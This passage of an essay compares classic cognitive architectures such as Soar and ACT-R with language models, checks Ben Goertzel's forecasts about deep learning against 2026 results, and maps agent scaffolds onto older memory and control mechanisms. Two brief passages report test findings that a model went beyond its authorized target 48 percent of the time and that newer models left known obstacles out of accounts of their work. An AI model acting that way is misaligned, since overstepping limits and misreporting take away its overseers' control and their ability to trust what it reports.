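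The shortage is a problem for psychology as well as engineering, because a memory mechanism that works on a few dozen facts may fail on a realistic number. In ACT-R, the boost that an item gives to a related fact is proportional to S − ln(fan), where the fan is the number of facts connected to the item. If S is 2, the boost is positive with a fan of 3. With a fan of 1,000, a modest estimate of what a cook knows about turkeys, the expression is about −4.9, so thinking about turkeys would make every fact about them harder to recall. A modeler can fix this by raising S, but an experiment with one or three facts per item would never have revealed the problem.

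The second fault concerns how people classify things. Psychologists have proposed several kinds of mental representation, and there is evidence that people use more than one:

| Representation | What memory holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Necessary and sufficient conditions | A triangle is a polygon with three sides |
| Prototype | The typical features of a category | Something that has fur, barks and wags its tail is a dog |
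| Exemplar | Particular cases | A penguin is a bird because it resembles a penguin seen before |
| Theory | Beliefs about causes | Flipping the switch will turn on the light |

Classifying something by its typical features can give a different result from classifying it by definition. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, give the example of a whale, which has the typical features of a fish but meets the definition of a mammal. Soar can store both descriptions, but its design does not specify how they should interact when they conflict. ACT-R can classify by prototype or by exemplar, but the modeler has to choose which. In both architectures, a person makes a judgment that the agent was supposed to make.

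Several groups tried to import knowledge in bulk. One connected ACT-R to Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Dario Salvucci connected ACT-R to DBpedia, a structured version of Wikipedia, and researchers loaded the dictionary database WordNet into both ACT-R and Soar. Chella and colleagues consider such imports necessary for giving architectures enough knowledge but insufficient for giving them the types of knowledge they need, because these resources mostly describe concepts in the classical way, by necessary and sufficient conditions.

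Cyc's size supports their point better than their own argument does. They put it at more than 230,000 concepts, while an early estimate of human long-term memory was about 100,000. By that estimate, connecting ACT-R to Cyc should have given it more knowledge than a person has, though later estimates of the brain's capacity are much higher. Storage was not the obstacle either, since Soar can handle millions of items in real time. The agents lacked knowledge in a form they could apply to situations nobody had prepared them for.

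The DUAL PECCS system tried to supply more than one type of knowledge by combining Cyc with *conceptual spaces*, in which each dimension is a quality such as size or brightness. A concept is a region of the space, its prototype is the region's center, and a remembered case is a point, so the system can measure similarity as distance. Its developers connected it to ACT-R and CLARION, but Chella's group acknowledged that conceptual spaces still covered much less than the large hand-written resources. Language models also represent words as points in a space with many dimensions, but training determines where the points go.

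### Forty years of separate demonstrations

Less famous architectures were also short of knowledge. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that about 300 architectures existed and examined 84, 49 of which were still under active development. They found more than 900 projects built with these 84. Over a third of the projects were psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots.

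| Ability | What the review found among the 84 architectures |
|---|---|
| Learning of any kind | Absent from 19 |
| Learning from reward | Present in nearly half |
| Vision | Absent from almost half |
| Creative work, such as composing music | Present in 7 |

Some of these gaps were deliberate, since a program that predicts how long an air traffic controller will take over a task does not need to learn. The more damaging finding is that most of the architectures could not build up knowledge from one task to the next. Researchers wrote a separate model or supplied different parameters or a different knowledge base for each new task. The review singles out an architecture called SPA because one SPA model could do eight unrelated tasks without any such change.

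The tasks were narrow. Robots looked for a red ball or a soda can, and some recognized objects by barcodes that researchers had stuck on them. Programs that took spoken or written commands usually required a particular form and a small vocabulary. Experiments on human memory or attention covered only one aspect of an ability, and modelers often had to guess what the participants already knew. Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that such tests reveal little about what a system can do outside the laboratory.

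The review's counts, if anything, overstate the field's abilities. The review left out architectures that had no practical application, and credited each of the others with every ability that any of its models had shown. An architecture could therefore score well on vision, language and planning even if no single program had all three. The review also recorded only whether an ability was present, not how good it was. It is still hard to dismiss as evidence about breadth, because it covers dozens of independent teams, most of which ran into the same difficulty.

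### Expert hours and training runs

TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots, which have 8,000 rules, give a rough idea of the cost of continuing to write rules by hand. Suppose an engineer can write and test ten rules a day. The pilots' rules would then take 800 working days, or about three and a half years. A thousand occupations of similar difficulty would take 3,500 years of work, which would cost $700 million at $200,000 a year.

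That is a lot of money, but a government could pay it, so wages alone do not explain why nobody built a general machine this way. The estimate leaves out knowledge that all occupations share and no manual contains, such as the fact that guests who expect dinner at seven will be annoyed if it is served at ten. It also assumes that a thousand sets of rules would work together. In the R1-Soar experiments, some rules learned on one computer order did harm on another, even though all the orders belonged to the same job.

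Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that a symbolic architecture takes a lot of work to fill with knowledge but is then fully functional, whereas a neural network is easier to design but does nothing useful until someone trains it. Later training can also damage what the network learned earlier. But engineers can use the same training procedure on recipes, contracts and physics textbooks. They need more data and computation to cover more subjects, but they don't have to interview an expert and write new rules for each one.

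Centaur is a small example. Psychologists had developed the competing models separately for particular kinds of task, whereas Centaur's developers adapted one network to all the experiments in a single training run.

People still supplied the knowledge. Researchers had run the experiments, and the underlying language model had learned from text by a vast number of authors. Cyc's staff had to state each fact in a formal language for a machine, but most of these authors were writing for other people and for their own reasons, as when someone posts a recipe online. Training let engineers use that existing text, so adding another subject took little extra work where people had already written about it.

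### The Bitter Lesson and the replies

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, generalized this contrast in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson." He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and the methods that can use more of it, which he identified as search and learning, eventually perform far better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge people have already discovered.

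The essay generalizes from cases that Sutton selected, and its "long run" has no fixed length, which makes it difficult to refute. Even if it is right, building in knowledge was not necessarily a mistake at the time. The military wanted simulated pilots in the 1990s and could not have got them then by waiting twenty years for a better learning method. Language models seem to be another case in Sutton's favor, but in a 2025 interview he treated the question as open, because they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge.

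On a strict definition, a cognitive architecture already follows Sutton's advice, because it consists of general mechanisms, and Soar's are largely search and learning. But a faster computer only lets Soar search the eight puzzle more quickly and learn rules from the search sooner. Those rules make explicit what already followed from the description of the puzzle, and more searching can't teach the agent about anything outside it, such as turkeys. By contrast, if more text is available, a network in training can use additional computation to learn more from it.

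The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people design a good deal of structure into neural networks. For example, engineers design a *convolutional* network to scan every part of an image with the same small filter, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner are the same kind of thing. This is a good reason to think that architecture matters. It is weaker support for hand-written content, because the same filtering scheme works for cats, tumors and road signs, while TacAir-Soar's rules are specific to flying missions.

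Defenders of the older programs can also say that hand-coding was never the plan. Newell's group had given up on hand-coding in the 1970s, and the designers of both Soar and NARS expected their systems to learn. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos class chunking as a kind of *explanation-based learning*, which turns the explanation of one case into a general rule. They note that such learning makes an agent more efficient at similar problems without extending the range of problems it can solve. NARS is less limited because it can generalize from whatever statements it receives, but those statements have to be in its own formal language.

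So both designs needed a way to perceive the world without a person encoding it for them. Perception was the field's weakest area. Architectures without a camera usually received a ready-made list of objects and their positions, and systems that understood speech often relied on commercial software. Deep learning was by then much better at such tasks, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised that very few architectures used it.

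Cognitive architectures were also short of resources. None has ever had the money that companies now spend on training a single large model, and Goertzel gave OpenCog's lack of funding as a reason for his missed dates. Very few of the architectures in the review came from outside universities, and the average project had been running for about 15 years. Work was spread over hundreds of designs, only a third of the teams in the review had released their software, and starting again with a different design took years.

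But networks didn't begin with those resources either. The one that transformed computer vision in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games, though it depended on more than a million images that people had labeled. Larger networks kept doing better, which gave investors a reason to pay for them. Investors had much less evidence by which to judge cognitive architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only a handful of projects had tackled the problems of scale, and that papers tended to describe speed in words such as "real-time" without figures.

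### The fit between program and processor

Part of the difference in resources was a matter of luck with hardware. A graphics processor performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is how it colors the pixels of a screen. Most of the work in a neural network has the same form. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results:

yᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the jth input, wᵢⱼ is the weight of that input for unit i, and yᵢ is the total for unit i. The totals within a layer don't depend on one another, so the processor can calculate thousands of them at the same time.

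A search through OpenCog's Atomspace is much harder to divide up. To find out whether a guest thinks the turkey is undercooked, the program starts at the guest, follows a link to a belief, then follows another link from there. It can't follow the second link until it knows where the first one leads, and the items may be scattered across the computer's memory. Different searches also branch in different ways, while a graphics processor is fastest when all its parts do the same thing. In 2020, Goertzel admitted that OpenCog did not run particularly well on graphics processors. Soar's rule matching had similarly proved a bad fit for the Connection Machine's tens of thousands of processors in the 1980s.

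The video-game industry had paid for chips that happened to suit neural networks, while an equally good idea that needed fast access to scattered memory would have had to wait for someone to build a different chip. The success of networks is therefore weaker evidence for a general truth about minds. But a forecast that a certain design will lead to general intelligence still has to account for the machines available to run it, because a design that could work in principle may not succeed in practice without suitable hardware.

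The cognitive architectures that people built did not scale. They did not accumulate broad knowledge, and their designers found no way of supplying it that worked across subjects. These failures don't rule out a cognitive architecture that could scale, since nobody has given one as much data and computation as trained networks have had, along with a learning method able to use them. Such a design might well contain so many trained networks that people would disagree about whether to call it a cognitive architecture.

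An architecture might also be better than a network at learning from little experience. In 2022, Laird described a new project to build a single Soar agent that would learn to play Atari video games. His group hypothesized that the agent could learn orders of magnitude faster than systems that use deep reinforcement learning alone. They planned to give it general knowledge about two-dimensional games and let it learn the details of each game from simple instructions. The project was then at an early stage, but this kind of test could show an advantage for built-in structure when data are scarce.

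### Language models as a source of knowledge

Recent projects take the missing knowledge from a language model. CogRec, a 2025 recommendation system controlled by Soar, queries one whenever Soar reaches an impasse. Suppose a cook's oven breaks down at four o'clock and no rule proposes an operator. Soar sends a description of the situation to the language model, which returns a suggestion to cut up the turkey and use a covered grill. Soar turns the suggestion into a rule, so it can respond to the next oven failure without querying the model.

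This division of labor is attractive because nobody has to foresee the broken oven, and the agent asks the language model only when its own rules don't cover the situation. The new rule is also open to inspection, unlike the weights of the network that suggested it. Goertzel's OmegaClaw instead puts the language model in charge. If a language model could reliably translate English into Narsese, NARS could use ordinary text without a person translating it first.

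Storing a language model's answers as rules creates a problem. Chunking normally works out a new rule's conditions by tracing which facts the agent's reasoning used, but a language model's answer comes without such a trace. The suggestion to use the grill may have depended on the dry weather or on the turkey weighing only ten pounds, and Soar has no record of either. If the rule leaves out the weather, the agent may recommend grilling in the rain. If the suggestion was wrong, the agent will keep following it without asking the model again, so it needs some way to check an answer before storing it permanently.

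These systems also partly test the diagnosis. If Soar lacked only knowledge, a plentiful supply should make it broadly capable. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because the language model is already broadly capable without Soar. The combined system therefore needs to be compared with the same model working alone.

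## Predictions about the limits of deep learning, checked against results

Goertzel was willing to use a language model as one part of a larger system, but he did not expect one to become generally intelligent by itself. In a 2020 interview, he said that scaling up narrow methods would not lead to AGI, that the returns from scaling them would diminish within a decade, and that automatic programming might have limited impact until AGI was near. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) examined GPT-4 and similar models in detail and traced many of their weaknesses to the *transformer*, the type of neural network they use.

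He called the success of these models a "black swan event" and conceded that they already did things many experts had thought would require human-level AI. He also warned that any particular ability was fairly likely to have improved by the time people read the paper. Such improvement would not refute his observation that GPT-4 failed to factor large numbers in July 2023, but later results can refute his forecast that no variation on the same technology would reason at the level of PhD research.

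The table scores the forecasts, along with two by Soar researchers. Most of the claims are Goertzel's, so they test his judgment more than the Soar and ACT-R groups' judgment. The table defines AGI by his 2023 standard, as a system at least as intelligent as people in every major respect.

| Made | Claim | Fair test | Result by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues | Neural-level models will need the cognitive band's organization to do complex tasks | Complex work by networks that nobody organized this way | They do it, though training may have produced a similar organization | Wrong about design; otherwise unresolved |
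| 2020, Goertzel | Scaling narrow methods will not reach AGI | A scaled-up network reaches AGI | No agreed case | Unresolved |
| 2020, Goertzel | Returns will diminish within a decade | Progress slows by 2030 | Progress has sped up | Unresolved; evidence against |
| 2020, Goertzel | Automatic programming may have limited impact until AGI is near | Large impact long before AGI | Large impact on AI research | Unresolved |
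| 2022, Laird | A Soar agent could learn Atari games orders of magnitude faster than deep reinforcement learning alone | Both learn the same games | Project at an early stage when he described it | Unresolved |
| 2023, Goertzel | "No variation on transformers" will reason at the level of PhD research | Hard research problems | 98% on a very hard mathematics test; weaker where work needs judgment | Wrong in mathematics; otherwise unresolved |
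| 2023, Goertzel | Output will always be "a judicious recycling of what they have seen before" | New results that experts accept | Help with open mathematical problems | Probably wrong in mathematics; unresolved in art |
| 2023, Goertzel | Models can't keep "pursuing complex goals over time" without a very different design | Long tasks done without help | Tasks of about a working week | Wrong about persistence |
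| 2023, Goertzel | Goals in these systems don't arise and change as a person's do | A system that develops its own goals | People still set the tasks | Right so far |
| 2023, Goertzel | Models are "unable to handle moderately complex travel planning" without a better model of the world | Everyday planning | 80% on OpenAI's own test | Probably wrong |
| 2023, Goertzel | In standard use, they are not "computationally universal learning machines" | Mathematical proof | True, but external memory removes the limit | Right |
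| 2023, Goertzel | Incremental improvement is "not a viable approach" to human-level AGI | An improved language model reaches AGI | No agreed case | Unresolved |
| January 2026, Goertzel | Continued scaling "likely won't deliver this breakthrough," meaning AGI | A larger language model reaches AGI | No agreed case | Unresolved |

### Errors in long chains of reasoning

Goertzel's best argument was about reasoning in many steps. If one step is plausible nonsense, everything that depends on it is probably useless, so errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets n steps right is

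P = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step argument correctly 36 percent of the time and a 100-step argument less than 1 percent of the time. Goertzel thought developers might reduce errors enough to please users without making the models reliable enough for real work in science, economics or philosophy.

The mistakes he collected from 2023 are consistent with this. On one problem from a high school mathematics contest, GPT-4 used a sensible method and wrote a correct first equation, but then gave 5 as the greatest common divisor of a number and 18, although 5 does not divide 18. On SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems, no model scored above 36 percent, even with the help of other software.

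But the formula assumes that nobody catches a wrong step. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and has the model try again. The chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to about 90 percent, and for 100 steps it rises to about 59 percent. Goertzel had already described a similar method, in which GPT-4 wrote a program to check its own answer. This raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 54 to 84 percent. He considered such methods promising for practical applications but did not think they would lead to research-level reasoning.

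Goertzel was wrong about mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems. Goertzel had attributed GPT-4's success on the SAT, a US college admissions exam, to the exam's stereotyped questions, but that explanation is much less plausible for FrontierMath. However, a computer can check the answers to FrontierMath problems, which makes mathematics a favorable subject for a system that learns by trying many solutions.

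Work without checkable answers is a harder test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. However, the models still did worse than people on open-ended tasks that depend on judgment.

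In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap in data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Models there handled much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam attributes part of the difference to benchmark builders favoring tasks that software can mark as passed or failed.

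Goertzel's argument about compounding errors may therefore still apply to much office and research work. A model writing a proof can quickly detect a failed step, but if it misjudges what a client wants, nobody may notice for days.

### Recycling and discovery

Goertzel argued that language models produce both dull writing and false statements because they learn to predict likely text, which need not be interesting or true. When he asked GPT-4 for a poem in praise of failure in the style of the 1950s Beat poets, it wrote neat stanzas, and kept doing so after he told it not to. When he asked for music halfway between the country singer Garth Brooks and the composer Arnold Schoenberg, it invented a song called "The Twelve-Tone Two-Step."

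Goertzel compared the poem with one by Allen Ginsberg, while acknowledging that most people could not imitate as many poetic styles as GPT-4 did. Ginsberg is a demanding standard for a system meant to match people in general. But Goertzel's explanation was not limited to poetry. He thought these models represent knowledge mainly as a vast collection of special cases, with weights that determine which cases are relevant, and that they can learn more abstract representations only from a lot of repetitive data. He concluded that they would keep recombining what they had seen, and that "no amount of pasting other stuff on top of them" would change that.

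Mathematics offers a fairer test of this claim than poetry, because experts can establish whether a result is both new and correct. OpenAI says that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems. The company also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped formalize and verify it. At the time, the proof still needed independent scrutiny.

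If the proof holds up, Goertzel's claim will be wrong in any sense that matters for capability. A defender could still call the proof a recombination of known techniques, but that describes many human proofs too, so "recycling" would no longer distinguish language models from mathematicians.

In January 2026, Goertzel predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems that year, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, of which Navier–Stokes is one. This forecast has held up well so far. It is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view, unless he expected the contributions to come from a system not centered on a language model.

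Goertzel has not changed his mind about creativity in general. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His experience in the field gives his opinion weight, but his own ability is a very high standard, since most people could not do what he does even with more time.

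### Goals, plans and memory

In 2023, Goertzel used a distinction from Stan Franklin, the designer of LIDA, to class language models as programs rather than agents. Some developers had already tried to turn them into agents with systems such as AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 to plan how to achieve a user's goal and then carry out each step. Goertzel called such systems "extremely simplistic." He thought that language models could not pursue complex goals over time because they lacked the right kinds of memory, and that fixing this would require going well beyond current designs.

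Tasks that take a working week are strong evidence against that forecast. OpenAI also reports a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Sol's behavior was dangerous, but it did not show a system losing track of its goal.

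Goertzel also argued that human goals grow out of a person's life and change as the person develops. Someone studies for an exam because doing so fits the rest of their life, and this affects how they study. None of the recent results contradicts him, since somebody else set the task in every case. Soar doesn't choose its own top-level task either. But it isn't clear that a machine needs goals of this kind to be generally capable.

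Goertzel compared GPT-4 with people more systematically by using the Common Model of Cognition, to which he added some items of his own. He found that GPT-4 did well on language and had a sophisticated working memory for text, but had no procedural memory in the human sense. For example, it could suggest hotels and sights but could not plan a moderately complicated trip as a travel agent would. He attributed this to the lack of a good model of the world, which GPT-4 would need to work out what each step would change.

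HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test for which OpenAI had about 100 users write everyday tasks and the criteria for judging them. Astra scored 80 percent overall, compared with 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, which came out nine months earlier. It scored 98 percent on managing volunteers preparing for a flood and 90.4 percent on planning meals for a parent with diabetes. OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself, and planning meals is different from planning a trip. Still, a gain of about 31 points between two models in the same series suggests that everyday planning did not require a different kind of system.

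Goertzel proposed an unusually concrete test based on an application his team had built to find background music for an advertisement. People had to work out how to make its language model and music search engine work together. He wrote that AI would be a step closer to human ability in that area if a system could build such an application from a one-sentence request, and he thought upgrades to existing models might achieve this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's demonstrations included putting web applications online directly from prompts. That comes close to passing his test, although a company chooses which demonstrations to show.

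Goertzel's assessment has held up best on memory. GPT-4 kept no lifelong record of events and did not learn from its conversations. He expected leading companies to make upgrades including external memory, better planning with tools, and updating the network's weights as new data arrives. Some external memory has appeared, since OpenAI's everyday tasks require the model to use information from earlier chats. But retrieving a note is different from learning a skill, and a model could retrieve notes on a task it has done before and still perform it no better.

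Musser also counts learning among the weaknesses of current models. He quotes Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn much better. Bach's standard is stricter than Goertzel's, because people don't meet it. Goertzel put weight updates on his list of modest changes, so a language model that learned during use would not support his case for a new architecture.

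He was also right that GPT-4 was bad at noticing its own failures. When someone asked it to multiply 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944, it got the first three digits right, but its answer was about a thousand times too small. It then confidently listed incorrect factors for that answer. It never used the conversation as evidence that it could not do this kind of arithmetic.

Two newer models, from November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work, according to an OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Leaving out an obstacle differs from inventing a song, but both mislead a user who trusts the model. Goertzel predicted in January that 2026 would bring AI systems reliable enough for business decisions, by combining language models with symbolic reasoning tools. Better scores on mathematics tests do not settle that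 prediction, because an employer also needs to know when the system has failed.

### A proof about unaided networks

Goertzel's claim about computation is the only one that rests on a mathematical result. Michael Hahn had shown that the *attention* mechanism in transformers, which determines how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of the others, has trouble with some formal languages, such as strings of nested brackets. To handle deeper nesting, the network needs more layers or attention units as the input grows, so a network of fixed size has a limit that an ideal computer with unlimited memory does not.

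The result is correct, but Goertzel described its connection with the practical failures of language models as "fairly indirect." People rarely nest clauses deeply in ordinary language, and most of the tasks on which GPT-4 failed could be done by much simpler computation. He also reported that Dale Schuurmans had overcome the limit by connecting the language model Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory, without changing the model's weights. Schuurmans showed that the combination could imitate a universal Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer that can run any program.

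Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. That text works as a scratchpad, much as Goertzel suggested an added memory could. Since a scratchpad is enough to make a network universal, an unaided network's lack of universality does not seem to be a serious obstacle.

### Diminishing returns and automatic programming

The 2020 claim about diminishing returns has a deadline of 2030. It could mean that each extra dollar spent on computation will buy less progress, or that progress itself will slow. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a test score, going from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million and adds 10 points, and the next 10 points cost $90 million. The return on each dollar falls from the start, but progress stays steady as long as spending keeps multiplying, so the claim could be true in the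 first sense without a noticeable slowdown. The second meaning makes it a more interesting forecast about the limits of deep learning.

By late 2026 that had not happened. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the study most relevant to whether the pace can last.

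METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. This bears on Goertzel's claim about automatic programming. Faster research is better evidence of impact than the share of code that AI writes, which would be a poor test of the claim because a model can write a great deal of code that nobody needs. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement is also better evidence. thezvi reports that this was the first time OpenAI had released a model at that level.

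Even so, the claim can't be settled until we know when AGI will arrive, because Goertzel said that automatic programming might have limited impact *until AGI was near*. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as he now expects, a large impact in 2026 is what he predicted. If AGI is still decades away, he was wrong, though he could point out that he said only "might".

### Does a language model with tools still count as one?

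Current systems write out their reasoning, run programs, search the web and keep notes. People who doubted that language models would be enough can say these additions prove them right. Those who expected more from the models can answer that the model still does most of the reasoning and determines when to use each addition. The dispute is partly about words, but the definitions Goertzel gave in 2023 make it easier to settle.

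His category of contemporary language models covered chatbots, models with further training, and hybrids in which the language model was the main coordinator of the other parts and the user's main point of contact. He excluded systems in which the language model was one component among many and did not supply most of the intelligence. He also excluded radically new designs, such as a network trained together with a large knowledge graph or one that replaced backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights.

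Applied to systems from 2023 and later, the definition gives these results:

| System | What coordinates it | A language model by the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the mathematics software Wolfram Alpha | The language model | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools and memory | The language model | Yes, from what OpenAI has described |
| OmegaClaw | A language model, which can call two reasoning engines | Yes, if the model does most of the work |
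| CogRec | Soar | Probably not |
| Goertzel's plan for Hyperon with a language model inside | Several algorithms that share the Atomspace | No |

OpenAI credits Astra to research on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making the model do what people intend). None of these is radically new in Goertzel's sense, and he had noted that companies often used reinforcement learning to train language models. Astra's successes therefore count against the limits he predicted for systems of this kind. He can't cite the tools as support for his view, because he had already said that adding "plugins and external memories to a mixture of LLMs" offered no plausible account of how to reach human-like cognition.

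Under this definition, if his own project, OmegaClaw, became generally intelligent in its present form, that would refute his 2023 claim rather than confirm it.

Another passage in the same paper makes Goertzel's claims easier to defend. He wrote that putting a more human-like way of pursuing goals around a language model would soon turn into building a broader cognitive architecture, possibly with the language model at its center. By that description, some of today's agents might count as cognitive architectures. Goertzel admitted that the boundary was imprecise but thought there were no troublesome borderline cases yet, though there are now. The formal definition deserves more weight, because he wrote it to fix which systems his claims were about, before anyone knew the results.

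On this reading, the additions refute several of his specific forecasts but leave open his main conclusion, that such systems would not match people in every major respect with a realistic amount of computation. The systems still fall short on learning from experience and on work that needs judgment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI in September 2026, "I do think we're there," but AGI Society notes that he gave no definition or test. AGI Society also notes that Astra did very well at exploring unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and that the organization behind the puzzles had warned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

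Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. The first large language models were barely articulate but already general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task. He tells Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, since predicting text requires a lot of knowledge about the world and users can then ask for almost anything. Language also lets a model use other software where it is weak. By this standard, Goertzel's main claim was already false when he made it. But Goertzel was forecasting a much stronger achievement than this kind of generality, which does not show that a language model can do everything people can.

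Some of Goertzel's colleagues also expected more from language models than he did. One told him that what the models do on a small scale approximates what people do. Goertzel replied that artificial neurons are only crude copies of brain cells, that backpropagation is nothing like learning in the brain, and that engineers can produce similar behavior in many ways. This is a good reply to the claim that language models work like people, but it is much less useful as a forecast of what they can do. If many different designs can produce the same behavior, a design unlike the brain might produce all of it.

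## Which mechanisms reappear in today's agent scaffolds

Many parts of today's agent scaffolds, such as working memory and episodic memory, have the same names as parts of Soar. A shared name is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, so it helps to follow one agent through a task and compare each step with what Soar or ACT-R would do.

### A coding agent repairs a recipe site

In this invented example, a recipe website calculates roasting times at 13 minutes a pound. A cook enters a turkey's weight as 4.5 kilograms, about ten pounds, and the site gives 59 minutes instead of roughly 130. The owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The mechanisms in the example come from real systems.

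A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so with every call the scaffold must send it the owner's request, the code it has opened and the output of its latest commands. This text must fit in the model's *context window*, which serves as its working memory. As in Soar, new information affects the next step only by entering working memory. But Soar drops a proposal as soon as the facts behind it change, whereas when the coding agent edits a file, the old version stays in the context until the scaffold removes it, and the model may keep relying on it. The context window can hold a whole book and has no counterpart to ACT-R's buffers, which hold one chunk each.

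Next, the agent searches the site's code for the calculation and checks its notes from earlier jobs. Both steps resemble retrieval from declarative memory, but Theodore Sumers and colleagues, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, suggest counting a store as memory only if the agent controls it. By that test, the notes are memory, but the code is part of the outside world because other programmers also edit it.

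Some scaffolds rank memories in a way that resembles ACT-R's activation. Generative Agents, a 2023 program that runs characters in a simulated game world, scores each memory by how recent, important and relevant it is. ACT-R also combines recency with relevance. In a scaffold, though, a memory's age only lowers its rank, while ACT-R's equations predict how long a retrieval will take and how often it will fail.

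The agent soon enters a loop in which it writes a diagnosis, runs a test, reads the result and chooses what to do next. ReAct, a method from 2022, popularized this alternation of reasoning and acting. It resembles Soar's decision cycle, but Soar's rules usually propose several operators and compare them before a fixed procedure picks one. ReAct generates a single action, with no separate evaluation or selection. Tree of Thoughts is closer to Soar because it proposes several partial solutions, scores them and searches among them.

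A loop of sensing and acting is, on its own, weak evidence of a connection between today's agent scaffolds and cognitive architectures. A thermostat also has such a loop, and Newell and Simon once used rules for a thermostat to illustrate production systems.

The agent must also decide when to abandon its plan. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) connects this problem with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, an older family that commits to a plan and reconsiders it only under certain conditions. A scaffold can similarly continue through checked steps unless new evidence or a failed precondition triggers a change. Here, the agent would keep working on the calculation unless a test showed that the fault was in the entry form.

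The coding agent's first repair converts every weight from kilograms to pounds, including weights already in pounds. A test fails, the scaffold returns the error message, and the model tries again. This differs from most of Soar's impasses, which arise before an action, when the agent's knowledge doesn't settle what to do. The coding agent had already chosen an action, and it was wrong. A language model will almost always produce some next step, so it can be very unsure without the scaffold detecting it. A few systems do respond to uncertainty. KnowNo, for example, asks a person for help.

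The second repair, which converts only the weights in kilograms, works. The agent saves a script for checking units, much as Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working code as skills. Voyager's routine for fighting a zombie can call one for making a stone sword. Saving code this way turns one success into a procedure for later use, as chunking does in Soar.

Chunking, however, works out when a new rule applies by tracing the facts that led to the result. Voyager searches for a skill that seems relevant, so a similar coding agent could retrieve the unit script for a site where it doesn't apply. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes the same difference in Sumers and colleagues' framework, which prescribes no formal chunking mechanism. Voyager has the advantage of checking that code achieved its goal before saving it, whereas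 Soar can compile a rule from reasoning that nobody has tested in the world.

### CoALA and the templates that followed

Sumers's group called its framework CoALA, and it is the most explicit bridge between the two fields. It starts from the history of production systems, which began as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A rule might replace XYZ with XWZ. A language model takes a text X and adds a continuation Y, which one can write as another rule:

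X → X Y, with probability P(Y | X)

After reading X, a language model gives Y the probability P(Y | X). If a scaffold asks the model to answer a question Q, criticize the answer and then revise it, the text grows from Q to QA, QAC and finally QACA, where A is an answer and C is a criticism. Cognitive architectures had added memory and control to production systems, so Sumers and colleagues proposed adding both to language models.

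A CoALA agent has a working memory and up to three long-term memories, for events, facts and procedures. It can act on the outside world, or internally by retrieving, reasoning or learning. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

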